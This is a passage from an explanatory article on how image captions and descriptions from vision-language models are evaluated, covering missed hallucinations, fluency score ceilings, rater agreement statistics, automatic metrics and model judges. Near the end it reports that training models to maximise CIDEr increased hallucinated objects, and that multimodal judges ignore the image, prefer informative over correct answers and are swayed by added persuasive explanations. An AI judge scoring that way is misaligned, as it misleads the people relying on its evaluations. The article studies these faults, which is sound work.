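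The published examples mostly follow these rules. For a picture of a cat leaping at a dog's face, the annotator preferred a human caption that correctly described the leap to one by Qwen2-VL that described the cat as standing on its hind legs. For a mural, GPT-4o's "possibly a deity or spiritual figure" beat Llama's accurate but less informative "a woman". For a visibly scraped car, a caption that described the scrape beat one that reported "no apparent damage".

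Longer captions still tended to win. A rule that always chose the longer caption matched the votes 58.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a second human annotator when ties counted. The rule did best when the two models were far apart in quality. This pattern isn't necessarily a bias, since longer captions often include more of what is in the image.

It is harder to tell how many hallucinations the annotators missed. They were graduate students in natural language processing, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each vote. Captions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models, averaged about 148 words, so two of that length would leave less than half a second per word for both reading and checking. In a separate check on 400 pairs, annotators agreed 78% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to differing views about which parts of an image matter. But agreement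 doesn't measure how many errors people find, because two annotators can easily miss the same small mistake. A vote also doesn't show whether the annotator noticed an error in the winning caption and decided to tolerate it.

### Does fluency itself cause the misses?

A direct test would hold the facts in a caption fixed and change only the grammar. Raters would see the otter photo with either "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" or "Dog is play with frisbee on ground", and say whether the caption was accurate. The test would also need a true caption in both styles. To see why, suppose it produced these invented results:

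| | Fluent wording | Clumsy wording |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who report a factual error in the false caption | 60% | 80% |
| Raters who report a factual error in the true caption | 5% | 25% |

Raters catch more errors when the text is clumsy, but they also wrongly flag 25% of accurate captions, compared with 5% when the text is fluent. The clumsy wording makes them more suspicious of all captions but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

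None of the image studies described here ran this test, but a second experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users, came closest. It kept each caption's description the same and changed the words before it. Some people heard that there was an 80% chance the photo showed a cat on a counter, and others heard that there was a 20% chance the caption was wrong. For the four captions that fitted their tweets badly, all of which were at least partly false, emphasising the chance of error reduced average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Trust in captions that fitted well didn't change. This is good evidence that wording can affect trust while the facts stay the same, but the effect was small, and the experiment tested stated confidence rather than fluency, since every version was fluent.

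Reber and Schwarz also held the facts fixed, but varied how easy the text was to see. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone, and used expert annotators to allow for changes in the facts. Martindale and Carpuat compared errors of wording with errors of meaning. The studies by Huh, Gonzalez Penuela, Jiang, Cheng and their colleagues recorded what people believed or preferred without isolating the effect of the wording. Together, all these studies make it likely that fluent wording hides some errors, but they don't show how many visual errors people miss because of good grammar. For blind readers, being unable to see the image is probably a larger cause of missed errors than fluent wording, as the object recognition study suggests.

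### What helps people notice errors

Asking people to think about accuracy can help if they know enough to judge it. Brashier and colleagues (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had some participants rate how true each statement was when they first read it. Repeating false statements later did not make them more believable to these participants if they knew the correct answer. For someone judging a caption, being able to see the image is the equivalent of knowing the correct answer.

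The correlated translation scores suggest that giving raters separate scales for fluency and correctness doesn't fully separate the two judgments. It would be safer to have different people score each one, and to show the image only to those scoring correctness. Raters can also check a caption one claim at a time, which some projects do by marking the exact words that are wrong. This takes longer, but it makes the rater look for the dog and count the frisbees before giving a score.

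Blind readers need another source of information. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees tested apps on things they already knew, felt or shook packages, asked sighted people, or tried a second app. One man used an app to read the extension number on his office phone, then called the number to check it and reached the school counsellor. Another participant got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and didn't know which, if either, was right. Some wanted apps to report confidence levels, while others thought this would slow them down. Interviewees also wanted a way to challenge and correct results. Exploring an image by touch may also help. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), ImageExplorer, a system that lets people do this in several layers of detail, made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did.

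Chen, Iyer and Pavel automated the comparison between apps. Their system collects nine descriptions of an image, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and breaks the descriptions into small factual claims. It then merges the claims into one description that marks the alternatives, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood", and adds a summary of where the models agree and disagree. Each participant tried this combined version, a plain list of the nine descriptions, and a single description, with three images for each.

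| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the combined version, people correctly caught nine times as many false claims as with a single description but raised fewer than three times as many false alarms, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. Part of the gain is automatic, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. Their reasons also changed. With a single description, they mostly objected to missing detail, which is a poor guide to whether the stated details are true. With several, they relied almost entirely on contradictions. Contradictions expose errors only when the models make different mistakes.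 If all three wrote "dog" for the otter, the summary would list the dog as a point of agreement.

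## How fluency scores reach the top of the scale

Nearly all the text that current vision-language models write is well worded, so most of it gets the highest mark when people score it for fluency. One text may be elegant and another merely correct, but if both get the highest mark, the scores don't show the difference. This ceiling effect is stronger when the models write better or the standard for the highest mark is lower.

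### What a text needs to get a 5

In MMHE, the dataset from Oi and colleagues, the top score of 5 means that the text is "perfectly constructed with no grammatical errors or awkward phrasing". Matsuda and colleagues are less strict in LongCap-Arena, the collection of long captions on which they trained and tested VELA. A caption there can contain one error and still get a 5. They report an average length of 101 words, but their total word count implies about 73 words per caption.

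Allowing one error makes a large difference when models make few errors. Suppose three models make an error every 100, 200 and 500 words on average, and that errors occur independently. If λ is the expected number of errors in a caption, the chance of no errors is e^(−λ) and the chance of at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). The share of captions that deserve a 5 is then:

| Model's error rate | 100-word captions, no errors allowed | 100-word captions, one error allowed | 10-word captions, no errors allowed |
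|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 words | 37% | 74% | 90% |
| 1 in 200 words | 61% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 words | 82% | 98% | 98% |

The worst model makes five times as many errors as the best. When captions are long and a 5 requires text with no errors, the worst model gets a 5 less than half as often as the best, a gap of 45 percentage points. Allowing one error narrows the gap to 24 points. With ten-word captions, the gap is only 8 points even when no errors are allowed, because short texts have less room for errors. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors tend to cluster, as when a model gets stuck repeating a sentence. Raters also overlook some errors, which raises scores further.

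### Short captions in 2021

The THumB study by Kasai and colleagues, released in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, is an early record of the problem. It used 500 photos from MS-COCO, where captions average about ten words, according to Cheng and colleagues. Each photo had five captions, four from different models and one from a crowd worker. Raters saw the captions in shuffled order, without knowing the source of each.

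Kasai and colleagues first scored fluency from 1 to 5, then switched to subtracting penalties for fluency errors from the average of precision and recall. They subtracted 0.1 for a missing hyphen or a misspelling such as "cel phone", 0.2 for a more serious punctuation error, and at least 0.5 for a broken sentence. At least one native English speaker checked the fluency of every caption. The average penalty was 0.01.

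| Source of captions | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 |

VinVL-base lost about half a point in total over 500 captions, the same penalty as for five missing hyphens or one phrase like "donuts and doughnuts". The largest difference in fluency between any two sources was 0.018, compared with 0.53 for precision and 0.85 for recall. The fluency difference was also smaller than the margin of error on the totals (0.03 to 0.05).

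The human captions had the largest fluency penalty and the best total. One person wrote "Woman selling doughnuts with doughnut stock in the background", which lost 0.3 for its wording but got full marks for precision and recall. For the same photo, VinVL-large wrote "A woman standing behind a counter at a donut shop". That caption lost nothing for fluency but scored only 3 for recall because it left out that she was selling the donuts. A ranking by fluency alone would put the human captions last, behind those of four models that described the photos less well.

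The human total is somewhat inflated. Some crowd workers had written careless captions, so Kasai and colleagues drew a new human caption for the 13% of images where the original would have scored below 4. They made no such replacements for the models. But the replacements would have had to average about 2.4 points more than the originals to account for the whole lead of 0.31 over VinVL-large. The fluency result is even more secure. A fluency penalty lowers the total, so discarding captions with low totals would, if anything, have made the human captions look more fluent.

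### Other tasks and newer models

MMHE covers more tasks and later models. Three experts rated each of its 1,200 texts on five criteria, giving 18,000 judgments, of which 3,600 are ratings of fluency. The texts come from ten models from 2023 and 2024, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o. Each of the four tasks has 100 source items.

*HarmonicEval* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the MMHE paper, compared how the scores for each criterion were distributed. Fluency scores fell in a narrow range in most tasks, and 5 was by far the most common score. Correctness and completeness scores were spread widely in most tasks. Clarity and conciseness were in between, with many 5s but also a noticeable number of lower scores.

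The raters were native English speakers with expertise in proofreading, so an inability to recognise errors is unlikely to explain why they gave so many 5s. The number of 5s is also more striking because the standard for the top mark was strict. But the researchers asked the models for one-sentence captions and for answers of two or three sentences, and errors are easier to avoid in short texts. MMHE is therefore good evidence that fluency scores bunch at the top of the scale for short texts, but weaker evidence about descriptions of several paragraphs.

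The newest models in MMHE are from 2024. Later models probably write at least as well, so their fluency scores on the same tasks are more likely to cluster even closer to 5 than to spread out.

### What bunching does to the statistics

Suppose that 95% of texts score 5 for fluency and the other 5% score 4. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, is then 0.22. If equal numbers of texts scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it would be 1.41.

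A smaller spread lowers correlations even if raters are as careful as before. If *r* is the correlation across the full range of texts, and the spread of true quality shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If a rater's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the true quality of the texts, differences in quality account for 36% of the variance in the scores (0.6 squared), and the rater's inconsistency accounts for the other 64%. If the spread of quality then shrinks to a quarter of its original size, its contribution to the variance shrinks to a sixteenth, from 0.36 to 0.0225, while the contribution from inconsistency stays at 0.64. Quality now accounts for only 0.0225 out of 0.6625, or 3.4%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.18.

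The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and a constant amount of inconsistency, and it applies when the texts really have become more alike. A ceiling can also lower the correlation when the texts still differ but get the same top mark. A better scale can recover those differences, but it can't make the texts themselves more varied.

Bunching also makes raw agreement between raters look better than it is. Here are two raters' invented scores for 100 captions:

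| | Rater B gives 5 | Rater B gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A gives 5 | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A gives 4 | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 captions, which sounds excellent. But each rater marked down five captions, and they had only one of those in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If both raters gave 5s to a random 95% of captions, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Their observed agreement of 92% therefore gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The translation raters studied by Callison-Burch and colleagues agreed on fluency 40% of the time, but chance agreement was only 20%, so their kappa was higher, at 0.25.

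### How well single raters match the pooled scores

LongCap-Arena gives a real example of poor agreement on fluency. It has 7,805 long captions from ten models, including GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Matsuda and colleagues averaged the crowd workers' ratings. To see how well one person could reproduce these averages, they had six people rate the test captions, three for each of two test sets, which appear to contain 98 and 108 captions. The table gives the mean correlation between one person's scores and the crowd averages, multiplied by 100.

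| Criterion | TestA, tau-c | TestA, tau-b | TestB, tau-c | TestB, tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness (completeness) | 56.1 | 54.4 | 48.9 | 46.6 |
| Relevance (correctness) | 46.6 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 51.9 |
| Fluency | 24.5 | 32.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The paper's text gives different tau-c figures from the table, such as 28.1 and 23.4 for fluency. The table is probably right, because the differences the text reports between VELA and the human raters match the table's numbers, and Matsuda and colleagues repeat those numbers on their project page. Fluency comes last by a wide margin in both sets.

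Part of that margin comes from the choice of tau. Both versions start from *C* − *D*, the agreeing pairs minus the disagreeing ones, but they divide it differently:

τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*_A × *P*_B)

τ_c = 2*m*(*C* − *D*) / (*n*²(*m* − 1))

*P*_A is the number of pairs to which rater A gave two different scores, and *P*_B is the same for rater B. *n* is the number of captions, and *m* is the number of different scores each rater used (the smaller number, if the two counts differ).

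For the two raters above, *C* is 91, because the one caption that both marked down forms a pair with each of the 91 that both gave a 5. *D* is 4 × 4 = 16, so *C* − *D* is 75. Each rater gave different scores to the two captions in 5 × 95 = 475 pairs, so tau-b is 75/475, or 0.16. But tau-c is 4 × 75 / 10,000, or 0.03. Even if both raters had marked down the same five captions, tau-c would be only 0.19, while tau-b would be 1. Tau-c can therefore be low because of the ceiling, however well the raters agree.

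In LongCap-Arena, tau-b and tau-c differ by less than 2.5 points for descriptiveness and relevance. For fluency, tau-c is about 7 points lower than tau-b, as one would expect if fluency scores had more ties. Switching from tau-c to tau-b closes between a quarter and a third of the gap between relevance and fluency, so the rest of the gap needs another explanation.

### Ceiling or vague criteria?

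Agreement between raters may be low because the captions are so similar in fluency, or because the raters have different ideas of what fluency includes. A ceiling can lower tau-b as well as tau-c, because the order of captions near the top depends on very small differences. For example, if three raters give one caption 5, 5 and 5 and another 5, 5 and 4, the pooled scores are 5 and 4.67. A fourth rater who gives both captions a 5 cannot match that order, which may reflect only one rater's mood.

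The published examples show signs of both problems. One caption of a cobblestone courtyard mentioned a bench and two cars that weren't in the picture. Its pooled scores on the original five-point scale were 2.9 for relevance and 5 for fluency. Captions at the top of the fluency scale usually follow this pattern, with perfect wording and differences only in factual accuracy.

Another caption described a football stadium and kept repeating the sentence "The stadium is used for football matches." The grammar is fine, so a rater who counted errors could reasonably give it a 5, while one who followed the project's definition of fluency, which includes redundancy, would mark it down heavily. Its pooled score was 3, which could mean that everyone gave it a 3 or that some raters gave it a 5 and others a 1.

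VELA's results suggest that the captions differ in some consistent way. Its fluency scores had a tau-c of 57.4 with the pooled scores on TestA and 39.0 on TestB, well above the 24 or so for single raters. No program could do that if the pooled scores were pure noise. Some of VELA's lead comes from its scores rarely tying, because they can take any value, but it also leads by 23 and 8 points on tau-b. VELA may have learned the crowd's habits, such as a dislike of one model's style, rather than fluency.

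A ceiling alone therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and vague criteria probably account for some of it. To test this, people could rate the same captions again with an explicit rule about repetition. A substantial rise in agreement would mean the original criteria were too vague. If agreement barely changed, the ceiling or careless rating would be likelier explanations.

### Remedies and what they cost

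The easiest remedy is to make the top mark harder to get. In the error model above, requiring no errors in a 100-word caption instead of allowing one widens the gap between the best two models from 7 percentage points to 21. The new scores, however, can't be compared with the old ones. A stronger remedy is a finer scale, such as the 100-point scale that Kasai and colleagues note is used in the yearly machine translation evaluations. But one person's 85 may be another's 92, and if raters can't perceive the extra differences, a finer scale mostly adds noise.

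Averaging more raters reduces that noise. If two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is, by the Spearman-Brown formula,

*k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The two raters in the example have a correlation of 0.16. Three such raters would give a reliability of only 0.36, and ten would give about 0.65. If raters correlated at 0.5, three would be enough for 0.75. So a criterion with a ceiling needs far more raters to reach the same reliability as one without, even though it distinguishes the texts least.

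Counting errors, as THumB does, keeps texts with one error from sharing the top mark with texts that have none. It also records what went wrong. But it requires a longer set of rules and more careful raters. Kasai and colleagues used their first 50 images to work out the rules, and had to decide, for instance, that a duplicated word is five times as bad as a missing hyphen. Most captions will still have a count of zero. Suppose one model makes an error every 200 words and another every 500. In 100 captions of ten words each, they would make about five errors and two errors, a difference that could easily be chance. In 100 captions of 100 words each, they would make about 50 and 20, a clearer difference, but the raters would have ten times as much to read.

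Pairwise comparison has no top mark, so two captions that would both get a 5 can still be ranked if one reads better. It is slow, though. Cheng and colleagues' annotators spent more than 230 hours casting at least 6,000 votes on overall caption quality. For fluency, raters would often see two faultless texts and either declare a tie or choose on other grounds, such as length. Pairwise comparison also produces only a ranking, so it can't show whether the best text is good or the worst is bad.

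Harder inputs can reveal differences in fluency between models that score alike on easier ones. Cheng and colleagues point out that modern models can write long, detailed descriptions, but some researchers still test them on MS-COCO's short captions. Longer texts give models more chances to repeat themselves or become incoherent. But they take longer to rate, and an unusually difficult task may reveal little about how a model writes in ordinary use.

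Adding badly written texts to the test set is a poor substitute for harder inputs. Suppose the two raters above also scored ten captions of scrambled words, and both gave all ten a 1. Kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.70, although the raters would disagree about the original 100 captions as much as before.

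## What automatic metrics and model judges respond to

Few programs that score image descriptions measure fluency directly. Most produce a single number, which can go up because a caption is more accurate, better worded, longer, or closer to the words people happened to use for the same image.

### Word overlap

BLEU starts from the share of a caption's word sequences that also occur in the human-written captions. If *p*₁ is that share for single words, *p*₂ for two-word sequences and so on up to length *N*, then

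BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

*B* is the penalty for short captions. If *c* is the caption's length and *r* is the length of the human-written caption, *B* is 1 when *c* ≥ *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* < *r*. *N* is usually 4, but 2 is enough for an example. Suppose the human-written caption is "an otter playing with two frisbees on the ground".

| Caption | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | BLEU (*N* = 2) |
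|---|---|---|---|
| A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground | 5/9 | 3/8 | 0.46 |
| A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees | 5/11 | 2/10 | 0.30 |
| Ground the on frisbee a with playing dog a | 5/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The reversed caption scores zero, so BLEU depends on word order and can penalise broken grammar. But it penalises "next to" in the otter caption for the same reason: the human-written caption doesn't contain that phrase.

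A caption's CIDEr score can also change a lot when its grammar and factual accuracy stay the same. Kasai and colleagues describe two machine captions that differ in one verb. "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2, and the same sentence with "spraying" scored 205.2. A human caption for the photo scored only 120.5, even though it also mentioned a rainbow that both machine captions left out. Over all 500 photos, BLEU ranked the human captions below those of all four models, but raters ranked them first.

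Length matters even more. When Sarto and colleagues asked the model InstructBLIP for brief descriptions, it wrote about 10 words per image and got a CIDEr score of 142.2. With its default prompt, it wrote about 43 words and the score fell to 2.8. The human-written captions were about 10 words long, so even a good detailed description could not match them closely.

### Higher scores and more invented objects

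Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested whether such scores reveal hallucinated objects. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR checks captions for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. It counts an object as hallucinated if it appears neither in the labels that people drew on the image nor in any of the human-written captions. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photo with no bench. One of the caption's three objects is hallucinated, so its CHAIR_i is 0.33. Another model's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone, but the caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, 0.87 to 0.54.

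Developers at the time often trained captioning models to maximise CIDEr itself. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after this training.

| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object, ordinary training | Captions with a hallucinated object, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
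| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Training five models to raise their CIDEr scores raised the scores of all five, but three of them also hallucinated more. Under ordinary training, models with higher CIDEr scores hallucinated less, so CIDEr was a reasonable guide to which model was more accurate until developers began training models to raise it. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalises an invented object too lightly, since a caption that contains one can still match many other words.

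Later studies agreed that these metrics are too lenient. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, tested captions with one wrong noun and confirmed that traditional scores can miss such errors, especially when there are few human-written captions to compare with. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites two further studies with similar findings. CHAIR also misses some errors because it only checks for objects on a fixed list. It would catch the "dog" in the caption that mistook the otter for a dog, but not an "otter" in a caption for a photo of a beaver, because neither animal is on the list. According to Sarto and colleagues, a newer measure called ALOHa removes this limit by using a language model to pick out the objects and comparing them by meaning.

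### Image-text similarity

If **v** is CLIP's vector for the image and **c** its vector for the caption, then

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.32 gives a score of 0.80.

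A caption gets a high CLIPScore if it resembles the text that accompanied similar images in CLIP's training data. CLIP learned by matching captions to their own images and not to others. The right nouns are probably enough for most of those matches, so CLIP could make them without learning much about grammar or precise facts. In the data from Kasai and colleagues, CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.28 with recall but only 0.17 with precision, so it tracked a caption's coverage better than its accuracy. The standard CLIP model reads at most 77 tokens, so an error near the end of a long description can't affect the score unless someone splits the text first.

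### Model judges

FLEUR prompts the model LLaVA-1.5 to grade a caption from 0.0 to 1.0, then averages the possible digits, weighting each by its probability, as HarmonicEval does. G-VEval does something similar with GPT-4o, but first prompts it to reason step by step. Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2026) found in *DISCODE* that such models often give the digit 0 too much probability. Their method corrects this by pulling the probabilities towards a bell curve around the model's initial answer.

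They also had people choose the better of two captions for 6,000 images, including photos, paintings and rough sketches. Random guessing would match those choices half the time.

| Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 57.1% |
| CIDEr | 64.6% |
| CLIPScore | 75.3% |
| FLEUR | 76.7% |
| G-VEval | 81.0% |
| DISCODE | 83.6% |

Model judges clearly predict people's preferences better than word overlap does. The table doesn't show why, because the annotators weighed relevance, detail, correctness and fluency together. The captions came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so bad grammar probably decided few of the choices.

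### Do metrics measure fluency?

The organisers of a 2024 competition on detecting hallucinations wrote that current metrics are "most apt at describing fluency, rather than correctness" (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, *SemEval-2024 Task 6*). They said this in introductory remarks and did not measure it, and their competition covered translations, paraphrases and definitions, with no images. Measurements on image captions seem to contradict it. Kasai and colleagues tested eight metrics, including BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore, and all correlated below 0.1 with fluency. Oi and colleagues found similarly low correlations for the older metrics on the captions in MMHE. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, between each metric and the experts' ratings. GPT-FLEUR is FLEUR with GPT-4o in place of LLaVA.

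| Metric | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| CIDEr | 0.7 | −3.8 |
| CLIPScore | 20.2 | 3.2 |
| FLEUR | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| G-VEval | 43.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-FLEUR | 47.5 | 29.1 |
| HarmonicEval (separate score for each criterion) | 44.7 | 36.4 |

With only 300 captions, chance could move these figures by roughly 8 points either way, so the fluency results for BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore are indistinguishable from zero.

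Either these metrics don't measure fluency, or fluency varies too little among the captions for any metric to correlate with it. Lack of variation is a serious problem in the data from Kasai and colleagues, where the smallest penalty was 0.1 and the penalties for all 2,500 captions totaled about 21.5 points, so at most 215 captions (9%) could have been penalized. But this alone doesn't force correlations below 0.1. If 215 captions had equal penalties and received the lowest scores from a metric whose scores followed a bell curve, the correlation would be about 0.56.

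The MMHE figures are better evidence that the metrics differ. CLIPScore's correlation was 84% lower for fluency than for correctness, while FLEUR's was 28% lower and HarmonicEval's 19% lower. Lack of variation in fluency should have reduced every metric's correlation by a similar proportion, so it can't be the whole explanation. The texts did differ in fluency, and the model judges detected some of those differences. BLEU and CIDEr hardly tracked correctness either, so the ceiling doesn't explain their low fluency figures. On MMHE's questions about pictures, CIDEr's correlation with fluency was −26.0, so better-worded answers tended to score lower. The reference answers were probably very short, so a full sentence matched them poorly.

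The most direct test is to damage the wording and see whether the score falls. In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues altered 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia in ten ways. They tested two kinds of metric that need no human-written captions. Some, such as CLIPScore, measure how similar the image and text are. Others measure how probable the text is given the image, averaged over its tokens. The table shows how often the score correctly fell for a CLIP-based metric that also uses the surrounding article and for Frozen, a probability-based metric built on the language model GPT-2. These results are for the fifth of the data that the researchers set aside for testing.

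| Change to the description | CLIP-based metric | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 67.6% | 100% |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9% | 0% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5% | 2.4% |
| Description taken from another image | 100% | 66.7% |

The CLIP-based metric always gave the wrong description a lower score, but it didn't lower the score for about a third of the scrambled descriptions. Where it did, some of the drop may have been for content, since shuffling "a red shirt and blue pants" also makes it unclear which item is red. Frozen always gave scrambled descriptions a lower score, but repetition always raised its score. A sentence that has just appeared is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average probability.

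A probability-based score includes the language prior, and the remark by Mickus and colleagues fits this kind of metric well. The best probability-based version of another model, BLIP-2, reliably detected scrambled words but scored more than half of the descriptions higher when they were paired with the wrong image. Still, "fluency" only loosely describes what the score measures, because the score also favors descriptions that say everything twice, and repetition doesn't make a description more fluent. The remark is wrong about CLIPScore, which misses errors in fluent descriptions but also measures fluency poorly.

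Kreiss and colleagues fixed some of these faults by further training the metrics on human ratings and altered descriptions. The CLIP-based metric then detected 91.9% of the shuffled descriptions and all of the repeated ones, but its correlation with people's overall ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Frozen still scored every repeated description higher than the original.

### Fluency scores for long captions

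Correlations with fluency are higher in LongCap-Arena, the collection of long captions from Matsuda and colleagues. CLIPScore reached a tau-c of 25.5 on one test set and 24.5 on the other. It could score this high without responding to wording, because the ten models that wrote the captions range from GPT-4o to much older systems. If the models that write better also describe images more accurately, a metric that measures only content will still correlate with fluency. BLEU's figures were 25.5 and −3.5, so its correlation depends heavily on the sample.

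VELA, the metric Matsuda and colleagues trained on these ratings, gives better evidence because they could remove parts of it. One branch is a small language model that takes the caption and human-written descriptions as input, but not the image. The other branch compares the caption with the image using a version of CLIP for long texts.

| Version of VELA | Fluency, TestA | Fluency, TestB | Relevance (correctness), TestA | Relevance (correctness), TestB |
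|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text branch only | 56.3 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 49.5 |
| Image branch only | 11.6 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 28.8 |
| Both branches | 57.4 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 52.3 |

For fluency, the image adds about one point or less, which is within the variation between training runs. This is expected from the definition of fluency. More surprisingly, the text branch does nearly as well as the full metric on correctness. The human-written descriptions cover much of what is in the image, so the text branch can catch many errors by comparing texts.

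GPT-4o did worse than VELA on both criteria. For example, people gave 3 out of 5 for fluency to the caption that kept repeating that the stadium is used for football matches, but GPT-4o gave it full marks. For the courtyard caption with an invented bench and two invented cars, GPT-4o's relevance score was equivalent to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.9 from people and 2.8 from VELA. Matsuda and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate VELA's successes, so the examples don't show how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes.

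FLEUR can also miss bad wording. Oi and colleagues tested it on a caption that broke off into computer code and started again, with the words "cars on the roadUIView the street scene at night". FLEUR barely penalized the error, while HarmonicEval lowered the caption's score.

### Do judges use the image?

A judge that receives an image may still decide mostly from the text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that adding the image improved judges' accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark of human preferences and less than 5% on another. This may be partly because the better answer is often recognisable from the text alone, as with the benchmark questions that models could answer without images. But the study also found that judges often chose a more informative answer over a correct one. Its measure of this bias was over 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 50% for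 the other models. The judges could often spot that the answer conflicted with the image, so poor vision doesn't explain their choices.

In one example from *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), the task was a calculation with numbers that appeared only in the image. When the image was missing, the judge still approved the answer because the arithmetic was consistent. When the researchers supplied a picture of elephants instead, the judge identified it as unrelated but treated this as irrelevant to the task, and again checked only whether the answer was internally consistent.

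Persuasive text can also change a judge's verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and added an explanation supporting the answer. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. The paper also checked whether the judge had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer. The same distinction applies to human raters who grow suspicious of all clumsy captions.

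These studies varied the amount of content in an answer or the quality of its argument, and none changed only the grammar. They are therefore good evidence that text can outweigh the image in a judge's decision, but only indirect evidence that fluency can. Fluency may affect scores more directly when judges score text like their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a captioning model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. If the same model gives such text higher scores as a judge, it will favour its own style, including familiar wording that doesn't fit the picture.

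### Scoring each criterion separately

One possible remedy is to ask the judge about each quality in a separate prompt. Oi and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-4o for a single overall score based on all five of their criteria. The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts' overall judgements.

| Method | Captions | Documents | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for an overall score | 76.5% | 75.9% | 72.0% |
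| Five prompts, plain average | 76.5% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Five prompts, HarmonicEval's weighting | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The gains are small for five times the cost, and more than half of the average gain comes from the weighting. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each task has only 100 source items. The single prompt did better on documents.

Separate prompts help more with measuring fluency itself. In all four tasks, HarmonicEval's fluency score correlated better with the experts' fluency ratings than GPT-FLEUR's overall score did, for example 51.9 against 35.0 for answers to questions about pictures. For correctness, the separate score did slightly worse than the overall one on both captions and picture questions. Asking GPT-4o specifically about correctness evidently doesn't make it much better at checking the image.

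## Tests that keep the wording fluent and change the facts

A metric's scores can correlate with human ratings even if the metric ignores the image, because more accurate captions are often better worded too. A cleaner test of grounding compares two equally well-written captions, only one of which fits the image. If the metric consistently scores the true caption higher, it must be using the image.

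The language prior makes this harder to arrange than it sounds. By the identity that splits a caption's probability into a wording part and an image part, a model's preference for a true caption T over a false caption F is

log [p(T | image) / p(F | image)] = log [p(T) / p(F)] + (image term for T − image term for F)

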